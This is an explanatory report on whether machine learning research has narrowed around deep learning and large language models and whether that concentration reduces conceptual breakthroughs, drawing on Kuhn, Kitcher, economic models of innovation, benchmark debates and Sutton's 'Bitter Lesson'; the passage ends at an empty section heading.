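# Research diversity in machine learning and its link to breakthroughs

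## The question and the ideas it rests on

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that people wrote by hand, as older methods did. Research diversity is how widely a field's work spreads over different directions. A field is concentrated when a large share of its work falls on a few directions. Machine learning has grown rapidly, and much of the growth has been in one family of methods. If most machine learning researchers work on the same few methods, do they find fewer new ideas, and is a new idea more likely to surprise them?

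The crowding is visible in conference programmes. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword. In 2025, 3,720 of 19,800 papers did, about 19%. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) uses a looser count, in which 2,260 of 5,410 posters at a single conference, or 41.8%, show some sign of work on large language models or similar general-purpose models. That source is a personal blog with overlapping categories, so the two figures don't make a trend. The gap between them is probably due largely to what each count accepts as work on a topic, a problem that affects every attempt to measure concentration.

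### Deep learning and large language models

Deep learning is now the dominant family of methods in machine learning. A deep learning system is a neural network, made of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that pass numbers forward through connections. The strengths of these connections are called weights, or parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures how far the network's output is from the target and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, using a huge set of examples. Nobody has to specify what a face looks like for the network to recognise one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the early layers of an image network may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

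A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, one fragment at a time, which the literature calls "autoregressive" prediction. Most leading LLMs are transformers, a network design whose "attention" mechanism determines which parts of the input matter most for the next prediction. Developers build an LLM in two main stages. Pre-training exposes the model to a broad range of text and uses most of the data and computing power. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics problems. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, though bigger pre-training runs still help.

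The field is less uniform than the phrase "everyone works on language models" suggests. Among the LLM posters in the PIRA Blog tally, 47.0% dealt with efficiency, 44.5% with evaluation, and 18.4% with the internal workings of models (again, the categories overlap). Whether this looks like a monoculture or a varied field depends on how finely the work is divided into categories. That choice also affects diversity indices, the formulas that summarize a field's variety in a single score.

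### Papers, citations and paradigms

Most of the evidence about what the field works on comes from its papers. A preprint is a paper posted online before other researchers have vetted it, and AI researchers mostly post theirs on arXiv, a public repository. Machine learning papers are vetted at conferences, which do much of the job that journals do in other fields. ICLR (2026), one of the leading conferences, received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews. It accepted 5,355 papers and gives its acceptance rate as 27.4%, which counts withdrawn papers as submissions. Among papers that received a decision, the rate was about 39%.

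A preprint count includes work that reviewers later reject, while a conference count covers only work that the field's own members have approved. The choice of conference also affects the count. Natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, has its own conferences, but *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) points out that the papers introducing GPT-3, InstructGPT and chain-of-thought prompting all appeared at a general machine learning conference. A count limited to NLP conferences would miss the papers that changed the field most.

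Each paper also lists the earlier works it draws on. These citations form a network that maps who built on whom. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) used citations to gauge how much company research influences the rest of the field. The disruption index uses the same kind of network to score the extent to which later papers cite a work without also citing what it built on. Both measures are indirect, because a citation strictly records only attention, and a paper can collect thousands of citations because many researchers use its dataset.

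Researchers in a concentrated field share a "paradigm", a term that the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn made famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn thought that mature sciences alternate between two phases. In "normal science", researchers share theories, instruments and values, and solve puzzles that they have good reason to think solvable. They ignore or explain away anomalies, the puzzles that resist solution, until especially troublesome ones accumulate and researchers lose confidence in the paradigm. The field then enters a crisis, which sometimes leads to a revolution in which a rival set of commitments takes over.

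Kuhn also used "paradigm" more narrowly, for a single achievement so impressive that others copy it. Such an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and it sets the standard for judging the answers. In machine learning the nearest equivalent is a paper whose method other researchers reuse and whose test scores they try to beat. In this report, a field's dominant paradigm is the set of methods, problems and standards of success that most of its members share at a given time. This fits Kuhn's account only loosely, because his examples come from astronomy, physics and chemistry, where a revolution usually follows a crisis of explanation. In an engineering field, a new method can become dominant by scoring higher, without any crisis.

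### Breakthroughs and capability jumps

A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea or method that redirects later research. A capability jump is a sudden rise in what AI systems can do, well above the previous trend. Newspapers and many researchers call both "breakthroughs", but the two can occur years apart.

Diffusion models, the technique behind many AI image generators, are a clear example of an idea that brought no immediate jump in results. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) borrowed from the physics of how ink spreads through water. Their procedure gradually adds random noise to an image until only static remains, and trains a network to reverse the process. The trained network can then turn fresh static into a new image. The early results were poor. In Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired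 Modern AI Art* (2023), Sohl-Dickstein recalled thinking, "I think that colored blob looks like a truck." A rival technique, the generative adversarial network (GAN), made better pictures much faster, and diffusion models went mostly unused. In 2019 Yang Song, then a doctoral student, developed a closely related method without having heard of them.

The jump came when Jonathan Ho saw how the two lines of work fitted together. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, wrote that to their knowledge nobody had yet shown that diffusion models could make high-quality images, and then showed it. On a standard set of small pictures their model scored 3.17 on a measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. The best GAN in the same class scored 3.26. A version of their own model that kept the training objective prescribed by the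 theory managed only 13.51, while a simplified objective gave the winning score. That suggests part of the five-year wait was for practical adjustments, with the central idea in plain view the whole time. Commercial image generators such as DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion followed. The crowd came last: Khanbayov and Kurban find almost no diffusion papers before 2021, about 128 in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025. (Deep learning itself, to which the field turned only after 2012, had waited far longer.)

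OpenAI built GPT-3, the language model it unveiled in 2020, mainly by scaling up its predecessor, GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) say they used the "same model and architecture as GPT-2", apart from a change to the attention pattern. The number of parameters grew from 1.5 billion to 175 billion, and the training text grew from 40 to 570 gigabytes. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few worked examples in its input, with no further training, which GPT-2 could do only weakly.

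Arithmetic shows the jump best, because Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of different sizes and gave them all the same problems. The second-largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time and every other operation less than 10% of the time. The largest got two-digit addition right 100% of the time and three-digit addition 80.2%. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems turned up in the training text.

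Whether GPT-3 was a "jump" depends on whether one looks at its arithmetic or at its error in predicting text, the quantity that training optimises, which fell smoothly with scale. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop on the model found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling, while one of them likened the steady growth with size to a law of physics. Although GPT-3 involved little new method, betting on scale was a contested judgement. Brown and colleagues quote researchers who had seen a small gain from doubling a model's size and decided that ever more hardware and data was not the way forward.

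The same argument about causes came up again after Anthropic, another AI company, released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Anthropic described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cautions against conflating the skill of finding a weakness with that of building an attack that uses it. The blog essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) attributes the improvement to cybersecurity training environments that Anthropic had added, perhaps for the first time. It argues more generally that spikes in one skill usually come from targeted data and environments, and seldom from a new architecture. This is one commentator's inference.

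### Three claims and two views

The worry about concentration in machine learning rests on a chain of three claims:

1. The field has narrowed.
2. Narrow fields make fewer conceptual breakthroughs.
3. The breakthroughs that do come will therefore surprise forecasters.

It is tempting to treat these as one argument, but each can be true without the others.

Even if machine learning research has narrowed, it may not have lost anything. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics after 2022, though computer science does look like an exception. *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay published by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, allows that concentration may make research more efficient by sparing people dead ends, and acknowledges that nobody has measured what is lost. Work outside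 language models can also grow in number while its share of the field shrinks. Without the language-model papers, Khanbayov and Kurban's 2025 total is still about 16,000, more than twice the number of papers of every kind in 2021. Many of the 16,000 also use deep learning, so they are not all outside the mainstream. But if breakthroughs depend on how many people explore a direction, rather than on what fraction of the field does, a field can concentrate and explore more at the same time.

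The second claim might hold for science in general, but it would have no bearing on machine learning if machine learning had not narrowed.

The third claim depends on the premise, usually unstated, that breakthroughs tend to come from neglected approaches while forecasters watch the popular ones. Neglected approaches are those that receive a very small share of the field's people, money or computing power. Forecasters could miss breakthroughs even in a very diverse field, since nobody can follow hundreds of small directions at once. GPT-3 is hard to fit to the premise because it can reasonably be described as coming from either a mainstream or a neglected approach. It was deep learning, which was mainstream by any standard, but in 2020 fewer than 340 of the 6,389 papers at those five conferences had a language-model keyword.

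The third claim also conflates ideas with capabilities. A breakthrough can upset a forecast of what AI systems will do only if it leads to a jump in capabilities, and the diffusion idea had been public, with working code, for five years before it led to one. Counting papers gives only a little warning of which topics will become popular. Khanbayov and Kurban fixed a warning rule on data up to 2021 and tested it against the surges of 2023 to 2025. The rule caught 63% of the surges, but only 27% of the topics it flagged went on to surge, though that is twice the base rate of 13.5%. The rule also predicts growth in publishing on a topic rather than growth in what AI systems can do.

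Some researchers hold that a field makes fewer breakthroughs when its research narrows, because new ideas often come from unusual combinations of old ones and a field that has dropped its alternatives has less to combine. Klinger and colleagues argue this at length, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) states that "Homogeneity kills research." These researchers also warn of lock-in, where a field keeps using one design because switching has become difficult, regardless of the design's merits.

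Others hold that focus produces breakthroughs, and they can cite Kuhn, who thought that normal science progresses only when a community is strongly committed to the same theories, methods and standards. People who agree on the fundamentals can stop arguing about them and build on one another's results. Their close work within the paradigm exposes the anomalies that start scientific revolutions.

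## The case that a narrow field finds fewer new ideas

Nobody knows in advance which of several designs will turn out best, or what faults the leading one will show once everybody relies on it. Narrowing is therefore a worry even if deep learning is a good method. Klinger and colleagues give three reasons, which they call resilience, inclusion and creativity, to keep working on several designs under this uncertainty.

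Resilience means having an alternative to switch to. Car makers spent generations improving the petrol engine, so when its effect on the climate became clear, the alternatives were far behind. In January 2022, Klinger and colleagues saw possible faults of that sort in deep learning: systems that failed in situations unlike their training data, high energy use, and datasets too big for anyone to clear of private or prejudiced material. Inclusion is about who benefits and has little to do with breakthroughs. Advertisers have far more training data than schools, and doctors may need to know why a system reached its answer, so one design is unlikely to suit them all.

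One argument is that new ideas come from unusual combinations of old ones, and Klinger and colleagues give examples from AI. Deep learning grew out of computer science and neuroscience. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with tree search, an older technique for looking ahead through possible moves. But an idea can be available without a large group working on it. Diffusion models took their central idea from physics, where no machine learning researcher had been working on it. So the recombination argument may show only that someone must know the old ideas well, which takes far fewer people than having a group work on each one.

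### Dividing people between a strong idea and a weak one

Diversity is also a hedge, and philosophers of science have formalized this argument. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher asked how a community should divide its members among rival methods when everyone agrees which method looks better. For example, suppose 100 researchers can work on two approaches to one problem. With n people on it, approach A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)) and approach B with probability 0.2(1 − e^(−n/20)), independently of each other. With unlimited staff, A would succeed 60% of the time and B 20%. On either approach, the first 20 people bring the chance of success to 63% of its maximum, the next 20 bring it to 86%, and more people after that add little.

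| People on A / B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.596 | 0 | 0.596 |
| 85 / 15 | 0.591 | 0.106 | 0.635 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.582 | 0.155 | 0.647 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.551 | 0.184 | 0.633 |

If all 100 researchers pick the approach more likely to work, they all choose A, and the chance of success is 0.596. Moving 30 of them to B raises it to 0.647. A's own chance of success falls by only 0.014, because 70 researchers are nearly as likely to succeed with it as 100. B now has a 0.155 chance of success, but this helps only in the 42% of cases where A fails, so it adds about 0.065 to the overall chance. The best split is near 68 researchers on A and 32 on B, but any split between 60/40 and 75/25 gives at least 0.644.

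Kitcher concluded that people who want credit can do better, as a group, than people who each back the likeliest method. Suppose everyone on an approach shares the credit equally if it succeeds. With all 100 people on A, each can expect about 0.006 of a success. The first to switch to B can expect almost 0.010, so people move to B until the expected shares match, at about 85 on A and 15 on B. The chance that at least one approach works is then 0.635, about three quarters of the way from the worst case to the best. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defended the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first on similar grounds. A second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, and he argued that the custom is well suited to allocating people efficiently in such cases.

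Crowding explains the remaining shortfall. At an 85/15 split, a person on A can expect 0.007 in credit, but adding one more person raises A's chance of success by only 0.0004. Nearly all the credit a newcomer can expect would otherwise have gone to colleagues.

The result depends on a few assumptions, the most important of which is diminishing returns. If A's chance of success rose in a straight line to 0.6 as people joined, it would be best to put everyone on A. The approaches must also fail for different reasons. If B could work only in cases where A works too, the 70/30 split would give 0.587, slightly worse than the 0.596 from putting everyone on A. This second assumption is a serious problem when applying the example to machine learning, because many alternatives to the leading design are also neural networks that learn from much the same data, and may well share its weaknesses.

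The size of the field matters as well. With 200 researchers, credit-seekers settle near 154 on A and 46 on B, and the chance of at least one success is 0.672. The best possible is 0.677, so the shortfall is less than half what it was with 100 people. By this reckoning a growing field can afford a dominant paradigm, because what counts is the number of people on the long shot and not their share. (Johan Chu and James Evans, in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), argue on the contrary that growth itself entrenches the best-known work.)

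### Private incentives to join the crowd

In this example, self-interest keeps 15 people working on the long shot. Explaining a field where hardly anyone works on the alternatives requires stronger forces, and economists have proposed several.

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows how crowding gets worse over time. In its simplest example, two researchers have two periods to work on two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A researcher working alone on either problem solves it with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. Any problem they don't solve in the first period is still available in the second. The expected total is 2.50 if both start on the valuable problem and 2.55 if they split up. But neither will switch, because doing so would reduce their own expected reward from 1.25 to 0.90. Both researchers would benefit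 from having the valuable problem still available in the second period, but only the one who switches gives up the chance to solve it in the first.

Patents can't fix this overcrowding, because they reward people for solved problems and the overcrowding is on open ones. Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate that misallocation could reduce the value of research by up to about 20% even when researchers never switch problems, and possibly by far more when they do. The bias towards "hot" areas depends on how returns diminish. In the version of their model without switching, researchers acting in their own interest would divide themselves ideally among problems if doubling a team always raised its chance of success by the same proportion, whatever its size. The model also deals with separate problems, whereas the dispute about machine learning is largely about rival approaches to the same ones.

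Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found that racing also leads firms to pursue easy projects at the expense of more valuable ones. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, give an example from a pandemic. A vaccine is worth 10 if it comes first and 5 if a drug already exists, while the drug is worth 6 if first and 3 after the vaccine. Developing the vaccine first yields 13 in total, compared with 11 for the drug first. But the drug is easier, and being first with something matters more when a firm has more rivals, which pushes firms toward the drug.

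They then used firms' choices in the first six months of Covid-19 to estimate that a planner acting for society would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines. This is rare evidence from real research decisions, but racing accounts for only a small part of the gap. Most of it disappears if firms are assumed to collect the full social value of what they invent. Diversity also has no value in itself in the model. Returns don't diminish, so the planner puts everyone on the best project, then everyone on the next. The model shows that competition can crowd firms into the wrong projects, but not that crowding itself is bad.

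Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, comes closest to explaining a near-total monoculture. A scientist divides time between a technology that people use now and an alternative that may replace it later. An improvement to the current technology pays at once. An improvement to the alternative pays only if the switch happens, and by then someone else may have built something better on top of it. Let x be the share of time spent on the current technology, h(x) the chance of improving it, p the chance of the switch, and v the chance that others overtake the work in the meantime. The scientist's best choice satisfies

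h′(x)[1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)] = h′(1 − x) · p(1 − v),

where h′ is the gain from a little more time. The left side is the value of an extra hour on the current technology and the right side is the value of an extra hour on the alternative. As v approaches 1, the right-hand factor p(1 − v) goes to zero, and so does work on the alternative.

Society has the opposite interest, because it benefits from later improvements whoever makes them. Suppose the chance of success grows with the square root of time spent, the switch has even odds, and each improvement adds 50% to quality. When v is 0.5, the scientist spends 96% of the time on the current technology, while a planner would choose 87%. When v is 0.9, the scientist spends 99.8% and the planner would choose 85%. The gap widens as a field moves faster. Machine learning looks like a field with a high v, since a good result may stand for only a few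 months.

Acemoglu's model fits research imperfectly, because his inventors get nothing when others build on their work, whereas researchers get citations. He also finds that differences among researchers help correct the problem, since those who are better suited to the alternative, unusually optimistic about it, or less concerned with rewards will work on it anyway. He adds a caution that advocates of diversity tend to leave out, which is that even several cases where more varied research would have produced better results in hindsight wouldn't show that it was the better choice beforehand.

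### Lock-in

An approach can lead without being the best. Arthur (1989) showed this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, using a model in which people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Suppose half of them value A ten points more than B, the other half value B ten points more than A, and every earlier adopter adds one point to a technology's value. At first people follow their tastes, and the order in which they happen to arrive gives one technology a small lead. Once A is more than ten adopters ahead, even those who prefer B do better with A, and from then on everyone chooses it. The winner may be the worse of the two. Arthur concluded that nobody can predict the winner from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand, and that standard taxes or subsidies won't easily dislodge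 it.

The standard example of a field getting stuck is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the layout because offices had the machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), disputed the evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. Klinger and colleagues add the example of nuclear reactors, where early military demand led the industry to settle on a light-water design less suited to civilian power. These cases show that fields can get stuck, but it is much harder to show that they got stuck on the wrong thing, since nobody developed the alternative far enough to compare.

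In AI, the adopters are researchers, and software, datasets, trained people and suitable chips accumulate around the designs they adopt. An idea's luck in finding suitable hardware is called the "hardware lottery". Klinger and colleagues describe a loop in which a design's success attracts investment, which pays for more data and computing infrastructure, which makes the design stronger. They expect companies to strengthen this loop, because a firm wants to use the same investment across many products and has little reason to maintain a rival design for everyone's benefit.

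Suppose that, in the 100-researcher example, B yields nothing until 25 people work on it, because it needs its own tools before anyone can make progress. The best split is still about 68/32, but a researcher who switches to B alone now earns nothing. Even with 25 people on B, each could expect only 0.0057 in credit, against 0.0078 for those on A. Everyone therefore ends up on A, and the chance of success falls back to 0.596. This is probably the best model of the present worry, since even a stubborn researcher can't keep a new design going alone if it looks convincing only after an expensive training run.

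### Benchmarks and safe gains

Researchers also need a way to tell which work is good, and in machine learning they usually use a benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe a benchmark as a problem, a standard dataset with a portion held back for testing, a scoring method, and a public ranking. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarking turned a field full of disagreement into a narrow one. They interviewed 45 people from across the history of AI and traced five families of methods through 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018.

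Koch and Peterson write that benchmarks at first coexisted with other standards. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave researchers a reason to invent methods that learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots. Koch and Peterson argue that when a paper needs a high score to get into a leading conference, the safest career move is to slightly improve the current best method. They found the same caution in industry, where a principal scientist at Apple told them that the gains from adding data and computing power might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

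*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes how benchmarks and deep learning reinforce each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large neural networks excel at it. The networks are opaque, which makes it harder to judge them by anything except benchmarks. In *Position*, an essay for the machine learning conference ICML, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) adds that reviewers take size and complexity as signs of depth. A simple idea then needs a large experiment before reviewers take it seriously, and small groups can't afford one.

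Benchmarks have also helped unfashionable ideas win acceptance. In 1987 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran a speech recognition contest between a system of hand-written rules and a statistical method that theory-minded linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical method won narrowly, then decisively a year later, settling a question that years of argument had not. But that method was already good enough to win. Benchmarks most disadvantage approaches that need years of work before they beat the incumbent. Diffusion models were not good enough to win when they first appeared, and a field that judged methods by their scores had good reason to prefer GANs until 2020.

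The mechanism is clearer than the amount of exploration lost to it. Koch and Peterson found that publishing on the other families of methods stayed roughly level after 2013 while deep learning soared, and they count that as decline because the field was growing exponentially. In the 100-researcher example, though, if the number of people on B stays constant, their work is just as valuable when more people join A. Koch and Peterson call it "unanswerable" whether monocultures are better or worse than basic science at producing knowledge.

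### Sharing results too quickly

Communication can narrow a field even when everyone in it is honestly seeking the truth. Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) begins with the example of stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria living in their stomachs, and most doctors dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

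Each scientist in Zollman's model tries whichever of two options currently looks better and shares the results with certain colleagues. If early bad luck puts everyone off the better option, nobody tests it again and the mistake is permanent. A few unlucky trials can cause this when every scientist sees every result. If scientists see only a few colleagues' results, some keep testing the unpopular option long enough to correct the misleading evidence. Sparsely connected communities found the better option more often, though more slowly. Stubborn initial beliefs had the same effect, but a community that was both stubborn and poorly connected never came to agree. Zollman concluded that diversity must be temporary to be useful.

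Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how far the finding extends by varying the settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Limited communication helped only where learning was hard, with few scientists, little data in each round and two options of nearly equal quality. Elsewhere, well-connected communities were just as reliable, and faster. Machine learning as a whole doesn't look like the hard case, since ICLR alone drew on more than 18,000 reviewers this year and most published methods are cheap to test on a small scale. Research at the largest scale looks more like the hard case, because only a handful of companies can afford to train a new design at full size. They may try it once or twice, and if the first attempt disappoints, few others can try again.

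## The case that focus is how a field advances

In *The Essential Tension*, a talk given in 1959 at a Utah conference on how to recognise scientific talent, Kuhn argued that scientists discover so much because they work inside a consensus they absorbed as students. Even the greatest, he said, hardly ever set out to start a revolution. He was replying to a view held by many psychologists at the time, that creative scientists shed their assumptions and think in many directions at once. J. P. Guilford had warned in 1950 that mass education discourages creativity because it stresses conformity, as Kindi recounts in *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition*.

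Kuhn's example of a field without a consensus was optics before Newton. People who studied light belonged to rival schools, and each writer had to start again by arguing about what light was. With a consensus, people also know exactly what to expect, so they notice when something is off. Mercury's orbit, for example, turns by about 574 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for about 531 of them. Astronomers noticed the remaining 43 only because they trusted the theory enough to calculate the rest, and Einstein's general relativity explained them in 1915. The "tension" in Kuhn's title is that scientists must trust a tradition enough to do such tedious work, yet be ready to drop it when it fails.

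Machine learning has a modest counterpart. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published formulas, known as scaling laws, for how a language model's error falls as developers add parameters, data and computing power. The formulas favoured spending most of any extra computing power on bigger models, and other companies largely did so. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested this advice by training more than 400 models, and found that the data should grow as fast as the model. Their 70-billion-parameter model beat one four times its size that was trained with about the same computing power. It's hard to see how a field split among ten designs would have caught that mistake, though correcting it did not overturn the paradigm.

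Kuhn limited his own claim. He wrote that, strictly, the professional group has to be both traditional and rebellious, not each scientist, which leaves room for a minority of dissenters. He also suspected that inventors and applied scientists would benefit from a broader and less rigid education, because no paradigm fully covers their problems. Much of machine learning is closer to invention than to a science like astronomy. Wray (2024), in *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science*, adds that Kuhn's argument rests on assumptions that held for individuals working in isolated disciplines. Most machine learning researchers work in teams and borrow from other fields. Anomalies are also harder to recognise in machine learning. When a language model fails at something, its developers can build a bigger one, and this has worked often enough that nobody can easily tell a real anomaly from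 a puzzle that a bigger model will soon solve.

### Shared tests

Defenders of benchmarks, which Koch and Peterson blame for the monoculture, see them as the reason the field learns so fast. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, credits the progress of machine learning to three habits: researchers share their data, share their code and compete on the same scored tasks. Each habit depends on the others. People who share data and code without a common task have nothing to compete on. The Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, had a common task and common data, but the teams mostly didn't share code, so others couldn't build on their work. With all three in place, a researcher can rerun a rival's experiment within minutes, change one thing and see whether the score improves. Finding out that an idea is bad may then take only an afternoon.

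Evidence from fields that lack common tests supports him. Scientists increasingly use machine learning to model physical systems such as fluid flows. According to *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025), that literature suffers from selective reporting and from weak baselines, where researchers compare their new method with a poor version of the old one. Researchers also often grade their own methods on test data they have already seen.

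Hardt (2025) reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that model rankings hold up even after thousands of people have tuned their models against the same public test sets for years. Statisticians would expect such tuning to make the results worthless, and the scores themselves do not hold up. Hardt also accepts that benchmarks narrow research goals and encourage gaming, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". But popular models come out in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a far larger collection of labelled photographs. Researchers then built ImageNot, a noisy set of web images meant to be as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the order was again the same. So a field that competed on one dataset for a decade did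 find out which designs were better, at least for images.

The critics' best evidence concerns smaller differences between methods. Diaz-Rodriguez cites work showing that which method wins can depend on the choice of test set, and that the random starting point of training can change results by more than a reported gain. This probably doesn't contradict Hardt, because large gaps between designs can survive a change of dataset while the small gaps that fill most papers don't. Small gaps can mislead researchers for years, as they did in metric learning, a subfield in which programs learn to judge how alike two things are. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) cites a study that found very little progress there over a decade after accounting for growth in computing power. Researchers had used more computing power to tune their new methods than the old ones. Benchmarks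 are supposed to weed out weak ideas quickly, but they did not do so in this subfield.

Hardt also thinks model rankings are becoming less stable. Nobody outside the developer knows what text a language model has trained on, so a worse model may score higher because its training data included more of the test. Developers now rank models by combining results from many tasks, and adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order of the top models.

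Shared tests can narrow research less if they score each method on several qualities. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) proposes this because reviewers in machine learning have dismissed algorithms over fractions of a percentage point. Shared tests also focus researchers on problems without necessarily focusing them on one method. Donoho notes that before deep learning, contests had already brought programs using a variety of techniques to human-level performance at recognizing faces, fingerprints, irises and voices.

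### The argument from scale

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), made the best-known argument for putting effort into a few general methods. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but then progress stalls and a simpler method that uses far more computing power eventually wins. In chess, deep search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods won, and deep learning then went further in the same direction. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

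Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if computing power were fixed because it changes little during one project, though it grows enormously over a decade. If expert knowledge helps a program as much as 16 times more computing power would, and the power that a given budget buys doubles every two years, the expert's program stays ahead of a general method for eight years. The lead would last forever if both programs gained equally from new hardware, so the argument depends on Sutton's further claim that built-in knowledge complicates a program and makes it worse at using more power. On this view, researchers who concentrate on scalable methods are following the evidence.

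Work by systems built on large language models has since strengthened the case. One example is the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the cheapest set of cables that connects a set of towns, given the price of each possible cable. Ideally the number of steps would grow only in proportion to the number of possible cables. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan achieved this with an algorithm that makes random choices. Without randomness, the best proven bound was Bernard Chazelle's from 2000, which is worse by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network anyone could build. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) achieved the ideal without randomness in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI",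 in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers checked, simplified and explained the work.

In 2002 Pettie and Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved was as fast as any of its kind, up to a constant factor, though they did not know how fast that was. If the new algorithm is possible, theirs has always run in linear time. The AI system therefore added an understanding of the problem, which is closer to a conceptual advance than a faster program would have been.

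A month earlier, OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is out of practical reach. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper horribly written but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Since a specialist considered the idea new to her field, it is now hard to maintain that the most crowded family of methods yields only refinements.

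But these are new ideas in mathematics, and the worry about narrowing concerns new ideas in machine learning. The results also don't separate the effect of scale from that of specialised training. They show a hint of crowding, too. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the long-open conjecture that one family of algebraic problems is harder than another, known as VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson gives different bounds for the two proofs, so the second wasn't pure repetition, but the same-day releases look like the racing that Hopenhayn and Squintani describe.

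The more serious difficulty is that Sutton's essay argues against following the crowd as much as for scale. Most computer chess researchers in 1997 were working on the wrong approach, and he writes that the breakthrough eventually comes from "an opposing approach". The methods he recommends, search and learning, are also much broader than large language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he doubted that language models are a good example of his lesson, because they learn by imitating what people have written. Someone who takes *The Bitter Lesson* seriously could reasonably conclude that the field should be looking for the next scalable method.

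### One method across many subfields

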